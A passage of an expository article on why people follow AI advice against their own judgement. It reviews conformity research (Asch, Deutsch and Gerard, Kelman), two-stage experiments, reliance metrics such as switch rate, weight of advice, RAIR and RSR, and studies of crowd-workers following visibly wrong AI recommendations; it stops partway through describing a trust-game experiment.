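# Adopting AI suggestions against one's own judgement, and interfaces that expose the conflict

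## What it means to adopt an AI suggestion against one's own judgement

An AI system that gives advice leaves the decision to a person. *Advice from artificial intelligence* (Baines, Dalal and colleagues, 2024) uses this distinction to exclude systems that act on their own. The person can reject the advice, and may have reason to if they have already reached a different conclusion, but people sometimes adopt it anyway. For example, a foundation reviewer might judge a grant application sound, then reject it after an AI tool screening the same applications marks it for rejection.

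The foundation's records now show a human and an AI in agreement. At least four different things could have produced that entry.

The tool may have persuaded her. It flagged a budget that does not add up, she checked, and she came to think the application deserved rejection before she rejected it.

She may have deferred while unsure. She still cannot find the fault, but she knows that she misses things and that the tool has a decent record, so she gives it the benefit of the doubt. If someone asked her whether the application was good, she would hesitate.

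She may have rejected the application while still thinking that it was good and the tool was wrong, perhaps because overruling the tool meant filling in a form that her supervisor would read. This is private disagreement, in which the user acts on a suggestion that she still thinks is wrong or contrary to her views.

Or she may never have noticed the conflict. She read forty applications in the morning, confirmed the tool's list in one go in the afternoon, and did not connect line 23 with the application she had liked.

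Her initial judgement (what she believed before she saw the AI's suggestion) and her final act are the same in all four versions. Only her state of mind when she acts differs, and the records don't include it.

### Over-reliance is a separate matter

Much of the research on AI advice concerns over-reliance, which means following AI advice when doing so makes the decision worse, typically because the advice is wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, give the common definition as adopting a wrong output, or delegating to a system when delegation is undesirable. They distinguish over-reliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, a psychological state that may or may not lead to it. A programmer who accepts suggested code with a security hole has over-relied on the tool, whether or not she trusts it.

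This definition doesn't depend on what the person thought beforehand, so over-reliance and acting against one's own judgement can each occur without the other. If the grant application was sound, the reviewer both over-relied and acted against her own judgement when she rejected it. If the tool had instead caught a forged letter of support, she would still have gone against her initial judgement, and against her current one too if she complied while disagreeing. But the decision would have improved, so she would not have over-relied. A colleague who rejects a sound application without opening the file, because the tool recommended it, over-relies but doesn't go against his own judgement, since he never formed one.

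Identifying over-reliance in this sense also requires knowing which decisions were worse. In *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, a 2025 workshop paper, Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues object that this works for predictions that can be checked at once but fails for evaluative judgements, such as choosing employees or students, where the correct answer is unknown or emerges only over many similar cases. They look at the reasoning instead, and describe over-reliance as accepting suggestions with little or no further evaluation. By their definition, the reviewer who confirmed the whole list in one go over-relied even if the tool was right, while the reviewer who checked the budget did not, even if she drew the wrong conclusion from it. Experiments commonly use the outcome-based sense, which readers can assume unless a study defines the word differently.

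Grant decisions are mostly evaluative, so nobody may ever establish whether the foundation should have funded the project. It is much easier to establish whether the reviewer signed a rejection that she believed to be a mistake. The foundation should arguably care about this in its own right, since it presumably employs her for her judgement.

### Yielding in Asch's line experiments

Psychologists worked out most of the vocabulary for these distinctions in the 1950s, using groups of people in place of the AI. *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) reports the best-known experiment. Asch seated one student with a group of confederates, usually seven to nine, who posed as fellow subjects. Everyone called out in turn which of three lines matched a standard line. On 12 of the 18 trials, the confederates unanimously gave the same wrong answer, which was off by 0.75 to 1.75 inches.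 The 123 real subjects, all male students at three American colleges, erred towards the majority on 36.8 per cent of those trials. In a control group of 37 students who wrote down their answers alone, the figure was under 1 per cent. Subjects varied widely, with about a quarter never yielding and 27 per cent yielding on eight or more of the 12 trials.

For the reviewer's case, Asch's follow-up interviews matter more than the percentages. Subjects who made the same number of errors had yielded for different reasons, and Asch distinguished three forms of yielding.

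Some participants yielded "at the level of action". They saw the lines clearly and did not think the group was right, but went along so as not to look peculiar. This is compliance, which means acting on a suggestion without believing it. The reviewer who rejects an application she still thinks is good is also complying.

Others yielded "at the level of judgment", quickly concluding that they were wrong and the others were right. They could conclude this without any change in what they saw. One student who yielded eight times described himself as "Visually sure I was right, judged that I certainly was wrong". He resembles the reviewer who defers without being able to find the fault, but he was more convinced that he was wrong than she is.

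In the rarest form of yielding, subjects seemed unaware that they had yielded and insisted that they had reported what they saw. Asch doubted that the lines had looked different to them. He thought they had more likely adopted the majority's answer without admitting it to themselves, but he had no direct test of this.

Asch's groups match the four outcomes only loosely. His confederates gave no reasons, so no subject could be persuaded by an argument. His unaware subjects had heard the conflicting answers, whereas a reviewer who confirms a whole list at once may not have noticed the conflicting recommendation. Asch also noted that many subjects did not fit neatly into one group.

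He also found the reverse of compliance. A few students became convinced that the majority was right but kept reporting their own answers, because they thought the task required it. A count of adopted suggestions would miss a change in belief that doesn't change behaviour.

Asking people afterwards is an imperfect solution because they may underreport how often they yielded. Asch asked 58 subjects how often they had answered as the others did against their own first choice. Apart from the independent subjects, nearly everyone gave too low a number, and the average gap between actual and reported errors was four. Some who had yielded ten times reported doing so twice. Asch suspected that they were mostly unwilling to admit it.

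It is less clear how much of this applies to other people and decades. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Effects of Others’ Examples and Opinions* reports that North Americans in later replications conformed somewhat less than Asch's students, and that rates differed between cultures, but that people everywhere still conformed a good deal.

### Why people yield, and how deep it goes

Asch's interviews suggested that people yield for more than one kind of reason. Deutsch and Gerard distinguished informational from normative influence in their 1955 paper, *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. Informational influence means following a source because one takes it to be evidence of what is correct. They defined normative influence as influence to conform to the positive expectations of another person, a group or oneself. Normative pressure has a similar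 meaning: following a source because departing from it feels illegitimate or socially risky. Both kinds of influence usually operate together, so separating them takes an experiment.

Deutsch and Gerard ran variations of Asch's procedure with 101 students at New York University, each of whom faced 24 trials in which the majority answered wrongly. Students who sat face to face with three confederates made an average of 7.08 errors in the majority's direction. When partitions hid the students from one another and they answered by pressing buttons, the average fell to 5.92. When the experimenters kept the partitions but told students that they formed a group, and that the groups with the fewest errors would win theatre tickets, the average rose to 12.47, about twice the previous figure. About half of the students in this condition mentioned feeling obliged to the others.

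Deutsch and Gerard attributed the influence that remained behind the partitions largely to information, since agreement among several people who see the same lines is evidence, even against one's own eyes. This is plausible, but the 5.92 does not measure that effect alone, because their questionnaires showed that many students had not realised their answers were anonymous. Each condition also had only 11 to 15 people.

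Herbert Kelman, a social psychologist at Harvard, was interested in how deep and how durable such changes are. The contrast he began from was between public conformity and private acceptance, which means changing one's actual belief to match the suggestion. Kelman (2006), in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, looks back on two of his early experiments. In the earlier one, published in 1953, seventh-grade pupils heard a message about comic books that went against their own attitudes and then wrote essays giving their views. Pupils whose instructions and promised reward pushed them hard towards the message conformed to it most in their essays. But the pupils with more freedom to choose changed their attitudes most, as measured by questionnaires before and after. So the pressure that produced the most agreement on paper did not produce the most agreement in fact. (Cognitive dissonance,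 the discomfort of acting against a belief, is one candidate explanation for results of this kind.)

In *Compliance, identification, and internalization*, Kelman (1958) tested when people express an opinion they have adopted from someone else. Black college freshmen listened to a recorded interview about the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. Depending on the version, the speaker came across as controlling rewards and punishments, as attractive, as credible, or as none of these. The students then filled in three questionnaires under different conditions. Whether they expressed opinions adopted from the speaker who controlled rewards and punishments depended on whether that speaker was monitoring them. With the attractive speaker, it depended on whether the speaker was on their minds, and with the credible speaker, it depended on neither.

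Kelman calls the three processes compliance, identification and internalization. Identification is hard to place in any two-way split, because the person believes the new opinion but the belief depends on the relationship with its source. If the reviewer agrees with the tool only while her supervisor can see her decisions, she is probably complying.

Why a person yields is related to how deeply they change, but does not fully determine it. The textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming* describes private acceptance as the normal result of informational influence. Normative pressure, however, can change behaviour alone, since a person can meet an expectation without believing anything new.

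### From a group of people to a machine

Deutsch and Gerard also briefly considered machines. They wrote that someone judging which of two lines is longer might well change their mind if a measuring instrument that had always been right gave a different answer. The same can happen with a "measuring or computing machine", they wrote, but one could hardly call the influence normative "except in the most indirect sense".

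For someone alone with a chatbot, this seems roughly right. In the reviewer's office, the indirect sense may matter more. The tool has no expectations of her, but her employer bought it and may expect her to follow it unless she can say why not. If her supervisor's screen shows only the cases where she overrides the tool, disagreeing exposes her to scrutiny that agreeing would avoid. These conditions are close to those under which Kelman found compliance. This is an argument by analogy, and the classic experiments cannot establish how strong the pressure is when an AI is involved.

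Their numbers apply even less well to AI advice. Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, reports errors on only 3.6 per cent of trials with a single opponent, against 31.8 per cent with three. The low figure for one opponent doesn't show that an AI tool, also a single source, would have little effect, because Asch's lone opponent was a fellow student contradicting something obvious. People mostly seek AI advice when they have real doubts, and from a source they may believe to be better than they are. Deutsch and Gerard found more yielding when the experimenter removed the lines before anyone answered, so that the students had to judge from memory.

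### What follows for the design of interfaces

Many of the interfaces meant to protect people's own judgement try to make the conflict visible. If the reviewer who confirmed the list in one go sees a line on the screen noting that she had rated this application as fundable, she learns of a conflict she had missed and may stop to reopen the file. The reviewer who complies while disagreeing learns nothing from the same line, because she knew about the conflict before she clicked and complied for some other reason.

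Asch's classroom experiment made disagreement easy to see. The lines stayed in view and subjects heard one person after another give the contrary answer, yet they went along with it on more than a third of the trials. When Asch asked 44 of the subjects whether the disagreements had concerned them, 82 per cent said yes, and concern bore no relation to how often they had yielded. Independent and yielding subjects differed in how they dealt with the conflict. This counts against the assumption that people who clearly see a conflict will follow their own judgement, though it would be rash to infer an effect size for software from it.

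Someone who complies probably needs the consequences of disagreeing to change. Asch found that one truthful partner in the room cut subjects' errors to a quarter. Deutsch and Gerard had some of the students behind partitions write down their own answer before learning the others' answers. Errors fell from 5.92 to 1.38 when the students signed the sheet and knew that the experimenter would collect it. They fell just as far, to 1.37, when the sheet was unsigned and nobody would collect it. When the students wrote on a pad that they wiped clean after each trial, errors fell only to 3.90. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that students with the unsigned sheet felt that others could see what they had written. If so, forming a judgement first helped somewhat, and having it on record where someone might see it helped much more. For the reviewer, this could mean recording her rating where a colleague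 will read it, so that abandoning it without a reason also has consequences.

None of this helps the reviewer who defers because she is unsure very much. She also knows that she and the tool disagree, but she has no way to tell which of them is right about this application. An interface that only encourages her to keep to her own judgement will make her decisions worse whenever the tool has detected something she missed.

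## How the conflict and its outcome are measured

An unsure reviewer would decide better if she knew how often the tool is right when she disagrees with it. The foundation can't work this out from its records, because they don't include what she thought before she saw the tool's answer. Experimenters who study AI advice avoid this problem by asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's.

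### The two-stage design

In a two-stage design, the experimenter records the user's answer before and after the AI gives its advice. The procedure comes from older research on advice between people. Psychologists call it the judge-advisor system because one person, the judge, makes the decision after hearing from an advisor. It is now standard in studies of AI advice too. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people follow AI advice when, and only when, they should. Twenty of them used a procedure of this kind.

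In a typical trial, described in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), the participant reads a profile of someone, makes a yes-or-no prediction about that person, and rates her confidence on a seven-point scale. The screen then shows the AI's prediction with an explanation in ordinary language. She has to pick out the features the AI highlighted, so that the experimenters know she has read the explanation. Then she predicts and rates her confidence again.

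A conflict occurs when a participant's first prediction differs from the AI's. Experimenters can then count how often participants keep their answer and how often they change it.

People in two-stage experiments enter their own answer before they study a different one, so they can hardly miss the conflict. These experiments therefore measure what people do about conflicts they have noticed. That isn't quite the situation in an office where the tool's list arrives in bulk, and a reviewer can confirm all of it without noticing that she disagrees with line 23.

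### How far people move towards the advice

When people choose between fixed options, the simplest measure is the switch rate, the share of disagreements in which the user changes to the AI's answer:

switch rate = disagreements in which the user switches to the AI's answer ÷ all initial disagreements

If the reviewer's first answer differs from the tool's on 38 applications and she adopts the tool's answer on 24 of them, her switch rate is 24/38, or 63 per cent. Many papers call this the "switch fraction", and it helps to check what they divide by. Raees and Papangelis describe it in their main text as a percentage of decisions, but divide by initial disagreements in their appendix. If the reviewer judged 100 applications in all, her 24 switches are 24 per cent of her decisions and 63 per cent of her initial disagreements.

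For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial)

Suppose someone first estimates 100, the AI suggests 140, and she settles on 130. She moved 30 of the 40 units towards the advice, so the weight is 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it fully. If her first estimate equals the advice, the formula divides by zero, so researchers drop the case.

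Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, used this measure in three online experiments with about 1,500 people, who guessed how many people were in a photograph. The algorithm was simulated. In the first two experiments, everyone received the true count as advice, labelled as either the output of an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or the average guess of 5,000 people.

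Their version of the formula takes the absolute values of the numerator and denominator, which loses the direction of the change. Someone who starts at 100, receives the advice 140 and retreats to 70 scores −0.75 on the signed formula but +0.75 on theirs, the same as someone who moved to 130. They also excluded 14 people from the first experiment who had adopted the advice every time or ignored it every time. That may suit their question of whether the label matters, but in a study of yielding it removes the people who yield most.

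An average weight can also mislead. An average of 0.5 could mean that everyone split the difference, or that half the participants adopted the advice and the other half ignored it. Only in the second case did anyone give up their own judgement altogether. The size of the disagreement also complicates measurement. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) summarises research finding that people often discount advice more when it is further from their first judgement, but it also cites clinicians who moved towards an algorithm's estimates even when they strongly disagreed at first.

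### Whether they move in the right direction

Neither measure takes account of who was right. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, complain that researchers often conflate how much people rely on AI with how good their decisions are. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of measures that keep the two apart by sorting the disagreements according to who had the correct answer:

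relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases in which the user was wrong at first, the AI was right, and the user switched ÷ all cases in which the user was wrong at first and the AI was right

relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases in which the user was right at first, the AI was wrong, and the user kept her answer ÷ all cases in which the user was right at first and the AI was wrong

Suppose reviewers check 100 applications for eligibility, a yes-or-no question that an auditor can settle later. The reviewer's first answer and the tool's are both right on 56 applications and both wrong on 6. Only the tool is right on 24, and only the reviewer is right on 14. Four reviewers with these same first answers could behave as follows.

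| Reviewer | Switches when only the tool is right (of 24) | Switches when only the reviewer is right (of 14) | Switch rate | RAIR | RSR | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70 |
| Always switches | 24 | 14 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 80 |
| Anna | 20 | 4 | 63% | 83% | 71% | 86 |
| Ben | 12 | 12 | 63% | 50% | 14% | 70 |

Anna and Ben have the same switch rate, but Anna switches mostly when the tool is right and ends up more accurate than the tool. Ben switches on nearly every application he had judged correctly, and ends up no more accurate than if he had never seen the tool's answers.

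Researchers need both measures because a change in the interface can raise one and lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with explanations that listed features, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation. An experimenter who had measured only RAIR would have reported an improvement. The sizes of both effects are very uncertain, with confidence intervals of 0.3 to 32.9 per cent for the gain and 1.0 to 24.6 per cent for the loss.

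A combined score can rise even when people get no better at overriding wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. The paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

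The term "over-reliance" needs the same care, because researchers calculate it in different ways. One common method, which 10 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used in some form, counts every wrong final answer that matches wrong advice. By this count, the reviewer who never switches over-relied on the tool in 6 of the 20 applications where it was wrong, even though she had made the same mistakes on her own. Schemmer and colleagues' measures leave those six cases out. In their appendix, Raees and Papangelis give another formula, which divides harmful switches by all initial disagreements. Ben's over-reliance is 18/20 (90 per cent) by the first method, 12/14 (86 per cent) by the second and 12/38 (32 per cent) by the third.

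There is no agreed threshold for calling someone's reliance excessive either. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists three criteria in use. The first is whether the user accepts advice more often than the system is accurate. Anna and Ben each end up agreeing with the tool on 86 applications, and the tool is right on 80, so both would count as over-reliant, even though Anna outperforms the tool. The second is whether the user accepts wrong suggestions at a higher rate than correct ones, which is true of Ben (90 against 85 per cent) but not of Anna (50 against 95). The third compares how often the user gives up a right answer for a wrong suggestion with how often they give up a wrong answer for a right one. Again, only Ben meets this criterion, which is the only one of the three based solely on conflicts.

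### When yielding is right

The counts in the example are what one would expect from a reviewer who is right 70 per cent of the time and a tool that is right 80 per cent of the time, if their errors are independent, meaning that the tool is no more likely to fail on the applications that she gets wrong. Multiplying the probabilities gives:

- both right: 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56
- only the tool right: 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24
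- only the reviewer right: 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14
- both wrong: 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06

The reviewer and the tool disagree in 0.24 + 0.14 = 0.38, or 38 per cent, of cases, and the tool is right in 0.24/0.38, or about 63 per cent, of those. If the reviewer knows nothing else, she should accept the tool's answer when they disagree.

Another reviewer, who is right 90 per cent of the time on her own, uses the same tool. The tool alone is right in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8 per cent of cases, and the reviewer alone is right in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18 per cent. When they disagree, the tool is right about 31 per cent of the time (0.08/0.26), so she should usually keep her answer. If the foundation buys a tool that is right 95 per cent of the time, the tool will be right in about 68 per cent of disagreements (0.095/0.14), and she should adopt its answer.

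In general, if the person is right with probability p and the AI with probability a, the AI's chance of being right in a disagreement is

a(1 − p) ÷ [a(1 − p) + p(1 − a)]

which is above one half exactly when a is greater than p. So the tool's track record alone can't tell the reviewer whether to yield. An 80 per cent record is a reason for one reviewer to give way and for another to stand firm. They may even be the same reviewer on different days, or on different material, if she is right 70 per cent of the time about budgets and 90 per cent about letters of support.

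Errors are often not independent. A smudged scan or a clever forgery may lead both the reviewer and the tool to the wrong answer. Suppose the reviewer is still right on 70 per cent of applications and the tool on 80 per cent, but both are wrong on 13 per cent, instead of the 6 per cent expected if their errors were independent. Then both are right on 63 per cent, only the tool is right on 17 per cent, and only the reviewer is right on 7 per cent. They now disagree on 24 per cent of applications, down from 38, and the tool is right in about 71 per cent of the disagreements, up from 63.

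Shared errors don't change whether the tool or the reviewer is more likely to be right when they disagree. The gap between "only the tool right" and "only the reviewer right" always equals the difference in their overall accuracy, here 10 points. But shared errors leave fewer disagreements, so the gap makes up a larger part of them. For the reviewer who is right 90 per cent of the time, this pushes the share of disagreements in which the weaker tool is right below 31 per cent.

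Overlapping errors also make agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right. If errors are independent, an answer shared by the tool and the reviewer who is right 70 per cent of the time is correct about 90 per cent of the time (0.56/0.62). With the overlap, this falls to about 83 per cent (0.63/0.76). An interface that shows people only their disagreements with the AI will not help them catch the mistakes they share with it.

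All of this assumes that there are only two possible answers. With three or more, the person and the AI can disagree and both be wrong, in which case neither yielding nor standing firm gives the right answer.

Anna's 86 right answers show that a person can do better than any blanket rule. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) use the person's first prediction to set a benchmark, which is the performance she would reach by optimally combining the information in her own predictions with the information in the AI's. If Anna had only the two yes-or-no answers, her best policy would be to follow the tool every time and get 80 right. To reach 86, she must know something more, such as which of her own answers were guesses.

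### Reversals in a perception task

*Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports a small experiment, preregistered in April 2023, that measured switching directly. The analysis covered 52 people recruited online. On each trial, a participant saw two patches of visual noise and chose the one that contained a faint striped pattern. The screen then showed her choice beside an adviser's and asked whether she wanted to change it. Each participant made 176 such decisions, half with an adviser who was supposedly another participant and half with one that was supposedly a computer algorithm. Both advisers were simulations with the same accuracy, modelled on people who had done the task earlier.

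The advice contradicted the participant's first choice on 36.07 per cent of trials, and participants reversed their choice on 29.51 per cent of those (the switch rate), or about 11 per cent of all trials. The final answers alone would show agreement with the adviser on roughly three-quarters of trials (assuming that participants rarely abandoned a shared answer), but not that most of this agreement preceded the advice.

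The simulated adviser performed like a person, so it was presumably about as accurate as the participants. If so, it was right in about half of the disagreements, and participants would have gained nothing by always yielding or never yielding. The benefit therefore depended on which choices they reversed, not on whether they reversed 30 per cent or some other share. By Colombatto and Fleming's account, participants had some ability to choose well, since they reversed more often when their first choice had been wrong. They also reversed more often when the adviser was labelled a "computer algorithm" and when the task was harder, chiefly on trials where they had started out wrong.

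The statistics in the paper are hard to reconcile with this account. Under the coding it describes, the positive coefficient for initial accuracy would mean more reversals after correct first choices. The estimated averages for the two labels, read in the usual way for this kind of model, would imply reversal rates of about 87 and 61 per cent, far above the overall rate of 29.51 per cent. If the analysis instead predicted keeping one's answer, the result for initial accuracy would match the paper's description, but the label effect would be in the opposite direction. Anyone relying on the label effect should first recheck it against the data.

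Experiments by Bogert and colleagues independently support the general direction, though. In the first, people gave the advice 0.15 more weight on hard photographs than on easy ones, and 0.11 more weight when the label attributed it to an algorithm. In the third, people gave less weight to advice that was 100 per cent too high than to accurate advice, and the drop was larger when the advice supposedly came from an algorithm.

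### What the measures miss

None of these measures shows whether the person still disagrees. A change from "left" to "right" counts as one switch, and as one correct or incorrect case in RAIR or RSR, whether the participant was persuaded, deferred while unsure, or merely complied.

General questionnaires about trust don't fill the gap. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of .425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendation, which accounts for only about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour. *Annie, Are You Okay?* cites a case in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it carried an AI label, yet the label changed neither their accuracy nor their reliance on the advice. Even a perfect measure of trust in the tool would be weak evidence of whether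 the reviewer believes what it says about line 23.

Of the measures that Raees and Papangelis list, the confidence rating comes closest to measuring the conflict. *More Isn't Always Better* and Bogert and colleagues both collected confidence ratings before and after the advice. However, people rate the answer they have just given. A participant who was fairly sure of "yes", switched to "no" and reports low confidence in "no" might be torn between the two, or might still think the answer is "yes". The scale does not let her report that she thinks her final answer is probably wrong.

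A belief rating would avoid this. The reviewer rates how likely it is that her *first* answer was correct, once before seeing the advice and once after her final decision. If she follows the tool and rejects the application, but her rating has only fallen from 80 per cent to 75, she is complying. If it has fallen to 20, the tool has convinced her, and if it has fallen to 50, she has deferred while unsure. The rating is easy to add and separates three of the four stories from the previous section with one question. However, she may adjust the second rating to match her decision, to avoid looking foolish to whoever reads it.

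To address that weakness, the experimenter can ask for the decision again in private, where no supervisor or colleague will see it, as researchers have done with moral dilemmas. A reviewer who officially rejects the application but would privately fund it has given way to normative pressure. If she gives the same answer in private, she may have been persuaded or may only be deferring, so the experimenter also needs a belief rating. The method depends on her believing that the answer is private, and many of Deutsch and Gerard's students did not believe this, even behind partitions. In an anonymous online experiment, nearly every answer is already private, so a small gap between public and private answers there would not show that the gap is small in an office.

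In a delayed retest, participants answer the same question days later without the advice. If a participant goes back to her first answer, she probably never accepted the AI's, but she might also have been persuaded and then forgotten why. If she repeats the AI's answer, she might only be remembering it. New questions that depend on the same point would help, as would a comparison group that answers twice without advice, since people also change their minds unprompted. The retest is the most expensive of the three remedies, but only it can show whether a change of belief lasts.

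For most purposes, a private belief rating taken right after the decision seems the most useful measure for the effort it takes. Retests matter more when the AI's suggestion concerns an opinion the person will use in later decisions.

### Whether the experiment itself changes what people do

Asking for a first answer, as the two-stage design does, may alter the behaviour being measured. People may think harder when they have to commit to an answer, and may then be reluctant to abandon it. This fits Deutsch and Gerard's finding that students yielded less once they had written down their own answers. If software users react similarly, switch rates from two-stage experiments understate how often people yield to a tool that shows its answer first. The rates could also overstate it, because a prompt such as "Would you like to change your initial choice?" may suggest that people should change their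 answer.

Experimenters can test this by asking only some participants for a first answer, as studies that evaluate the question as a protective measure do. Individual conflicts can't be recorded for people who see the advice straight away, but a third group that gets no advice would show how often they would have disagreed with the AI. The objection therefore affects how far the rates apply to other interfaces more than it affects comparisons between conditions that all use the same procedure.

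Repeated trials create a related problem, because after the first few, a participant's "initial" answer is no longer free of the AI's influence. In Bogert and colleagues' first experiment, participants whose advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm were as confident on the first photograph, before any advice, as those whose advice was labelled as coming from a crowd. Over all ten photographs, the algorithm group was more confident in its initial guesses and spent less time on them.

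Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, raised the broader objection that long series of trials may cause some of the over-reliance that experiments report. Experiments on AI advice often give people 20 to 50 tasks in a row, and participants may get tired and start accepting whatever the AI suggests.

In one study, 47 people read 50 short biographies and chose each person's occupation from five options, with predictions from a real statistical model on the screen. The biographies came in ten blocks of five, and exactly one prediction in each block was wrong. Some participants did all the blocks in one sitting, while others received one block at a time on their phones, at least an hour apart. Within each group, some also saw an explanation that highlighted the words that led to the prediction.

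Over-reliance, which here means agreeing with the wrong prediction, rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block, or some 13 points from the first block to the last, except in the group with short sessions and no explanations, where it fell slightly. People also spent less time on each task as they went on. This fits the objection, but short sessions should then have reduced over-reliance overall. Instead, one analysis found no significant difference between short and long sessions, and another found more over-reliance in the short ones. Participants complained about how many short sessions there were, so Zhang and colleagues suspect that these failed as a remedy. They also point out that people may come to trust an AI more over time, which would happen outside the laboratory too.

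Their experiment didn't record people's answers before showing them the prediction, so it can't distinguish those who gave way to a wrong prediction from those who misread the biography and made the same mistake on their own. Tired readers probably do both more often.

The objection is plausible but unproven, and it applies more to some workplaces than others. A participant judging her fiftieth biography is a poor stand-in for a doctor who consults a system twice a week, but a fairly good one for a reviewer with forty applications to get through before lunch. Differences in series length also make it risky to compare rates across experiments. Bogert and colleagues' participants judged ten photographs, while Colombatto and Fleming's made 176 decisions with advice after at least 152 without it. Reporting results block by block, as Zhang and colleagues did, would at least let readers see how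 participants behaved early on, before boredom could affect them.

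## Following AI advice that is visibly wrong

Colombatto and Fleming's participants were looking for a faint pattern in visual noise and could easily have been mistaken, so changing their answer often made sense. It is harder to explain why people would follow advice they could see was wrong just by looking. Even then, they haven't necessarily overruled their own judgement, because they may never have formed one.

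### Image tasks that people can do perfectly

Yotam Liel and Lior Zalmanson adapted their setup from research on social conformity, replacing the confederates with a supposed AI. For the earliest version of the work, *What If an AI Told You That 2 + 2 Is 5?* (2020), they recruited workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The workers did simple perceptual tasks in which an algorithm's mistakes are fairly visible. Liel and Zalmanson showed them misleading recommendations and led them to believe that an AI had calculated these.

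The journal paper *Turning Off Your Better Judgment* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2025) reports four studies in which 1,445 crowd-workers classified images. The workers could do these tasks perfectly without support, yet substantial percentages of them followed wrong recommendations. An earlier conference version, *Turning Off Your Better Judgement* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2023), reports three studies with 1,085 workers, who followed wrong recommendations on 8.8 to 26.5 per cent of tasks.

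These percentages include hardly any mistakes that people would have made anyway, though they may look modest next to others in this literature. When people do a task perfectly by themselves, nearly every wrong answer that matches the recommendation must be due to it.

Liel and Zalmanson also varied the supposed source. In the 2023 version, workers were more likely to follow a wrong recommendation when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed the same recommendation came from people. Workers also conformed less when they thought their decisions had a high real-life impact. Liel and Zalmanson had announced a search for ways to reduce conformity in the 2020 version, and perceived impact is the one they emphasize in both later versions.

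### Pressure, confidence or saved effort

Earlier research attributed such behaviour to confidence in the AI's judgement (informational influence) or to a wish to save attention. Liel and Zalmanson propose normative pressure as a third mechanism. They argue that algorithms have a certain legitimacy in workplaces and in society, which makes disagreeing with one uncomfortable.

Using easy tasks weakens both of the older explanations. Someone who can clearly see what an image shows doesn't need evidence from an AI, and she saves very little effort by not looking. But easy tasks don't rule out either explanation. Some of Asch's students saw the lines correctly and still concluded that their own eyes must be at fault, and a crowd-worker with a long queue of images saves some time by clicking whatever the AI recommends.

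The comparison between sources is evidence against the simplest version of the effort explanation, because copying a person's answer saves as much effort as copying an algorithm's. But it can't show whether workers follow the algorithm because they feel pressure to or because they have more confidence in it. They may think that an image classifier makes fewer mistakes than other workers do. They may then also check its answers less, so saved effort could still be part of the explanation.

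The direct evidence for pressure is a mediation analysis, which tests whether an effect shrinks once the proposed cause is statistically controlled for. Liel and Zalmanson measured how uncomfortable participants felt about disagreeing with the AI, and found that this discomfort statistically accounted for part of the over-reliance. The evidence would be stronger if they had made some participants more uncomfortable than others, instead of measuring the discomfort that was already there. The measure also doesn't distinguish a worker who is sure of her answer but worries how disagreeing will look from one who worries about being wrong because she suspects the AI has spotted something she missed.

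The result about impact doesn't settle why people follow the advice either. People who follow the AI to save effort would likely check more carefully when more depends on the answer. People who follow it because of social discomfort might put up with more of it when a mistake would hurt someone. Confidence in the AI alone explains the result less well, since a person who thinks the AI's judgement is better than hers has no reason to trust herself more when the stakes rise.

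The experiments make it unlikely that confidence in the AI explains all of the conformity, but they only partly separate normative pressure from the alternatives. Other experiments suggest that AI exerts less normative pressure than people do. If that holds here, something else must explain the extra conformity to the algorithm. A clearer test would vary whether anyone sees the worker disagree, as Deutsch and Gerard did with their partitions.

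The workers' ability to do the task perfectly shows that they could have formed a judgement contrary to the AI's, but not that they did. A worker who looked at the image almost certainly formed one, and if she then chose the AI's label, she either complied or decided not to trust her eyes. A worker who never looked had no judgement of her own to go against. The reported discomfort suggests that at least some workers noticed a conflict, but people can also feel uncomfortable about disagreeing in general without noticing that they disagreed about a particular image.

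### Advice that contradicts the evidence in a trust game

In *Trust and reliance on AI*, Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024) tested what people do when AI advice affects their own money and someone else's. Crowd-workers, by contrast, usually lose little when they mislabel an image.

The same team had described the design a year earlier in *Overtrust in Algorithms* (Schreck, Klingbell and Grüzner, 2023). Participants play several rounds of a modified trust game, a standard experiment in behavioural economics. In each round, one player either keeps a sum of money or hands all of it to a partner, in which case the sum triples. The partner then either keeps everything or returns half. The players change partners at random every round. In one predetermined round, the first player gets advice on what to do, based on the new partner's behaviour so far. The advice supposedly comes either from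 an expert or from an AI (a generative pre-trained transformer, the type of model behind ChatGPT).

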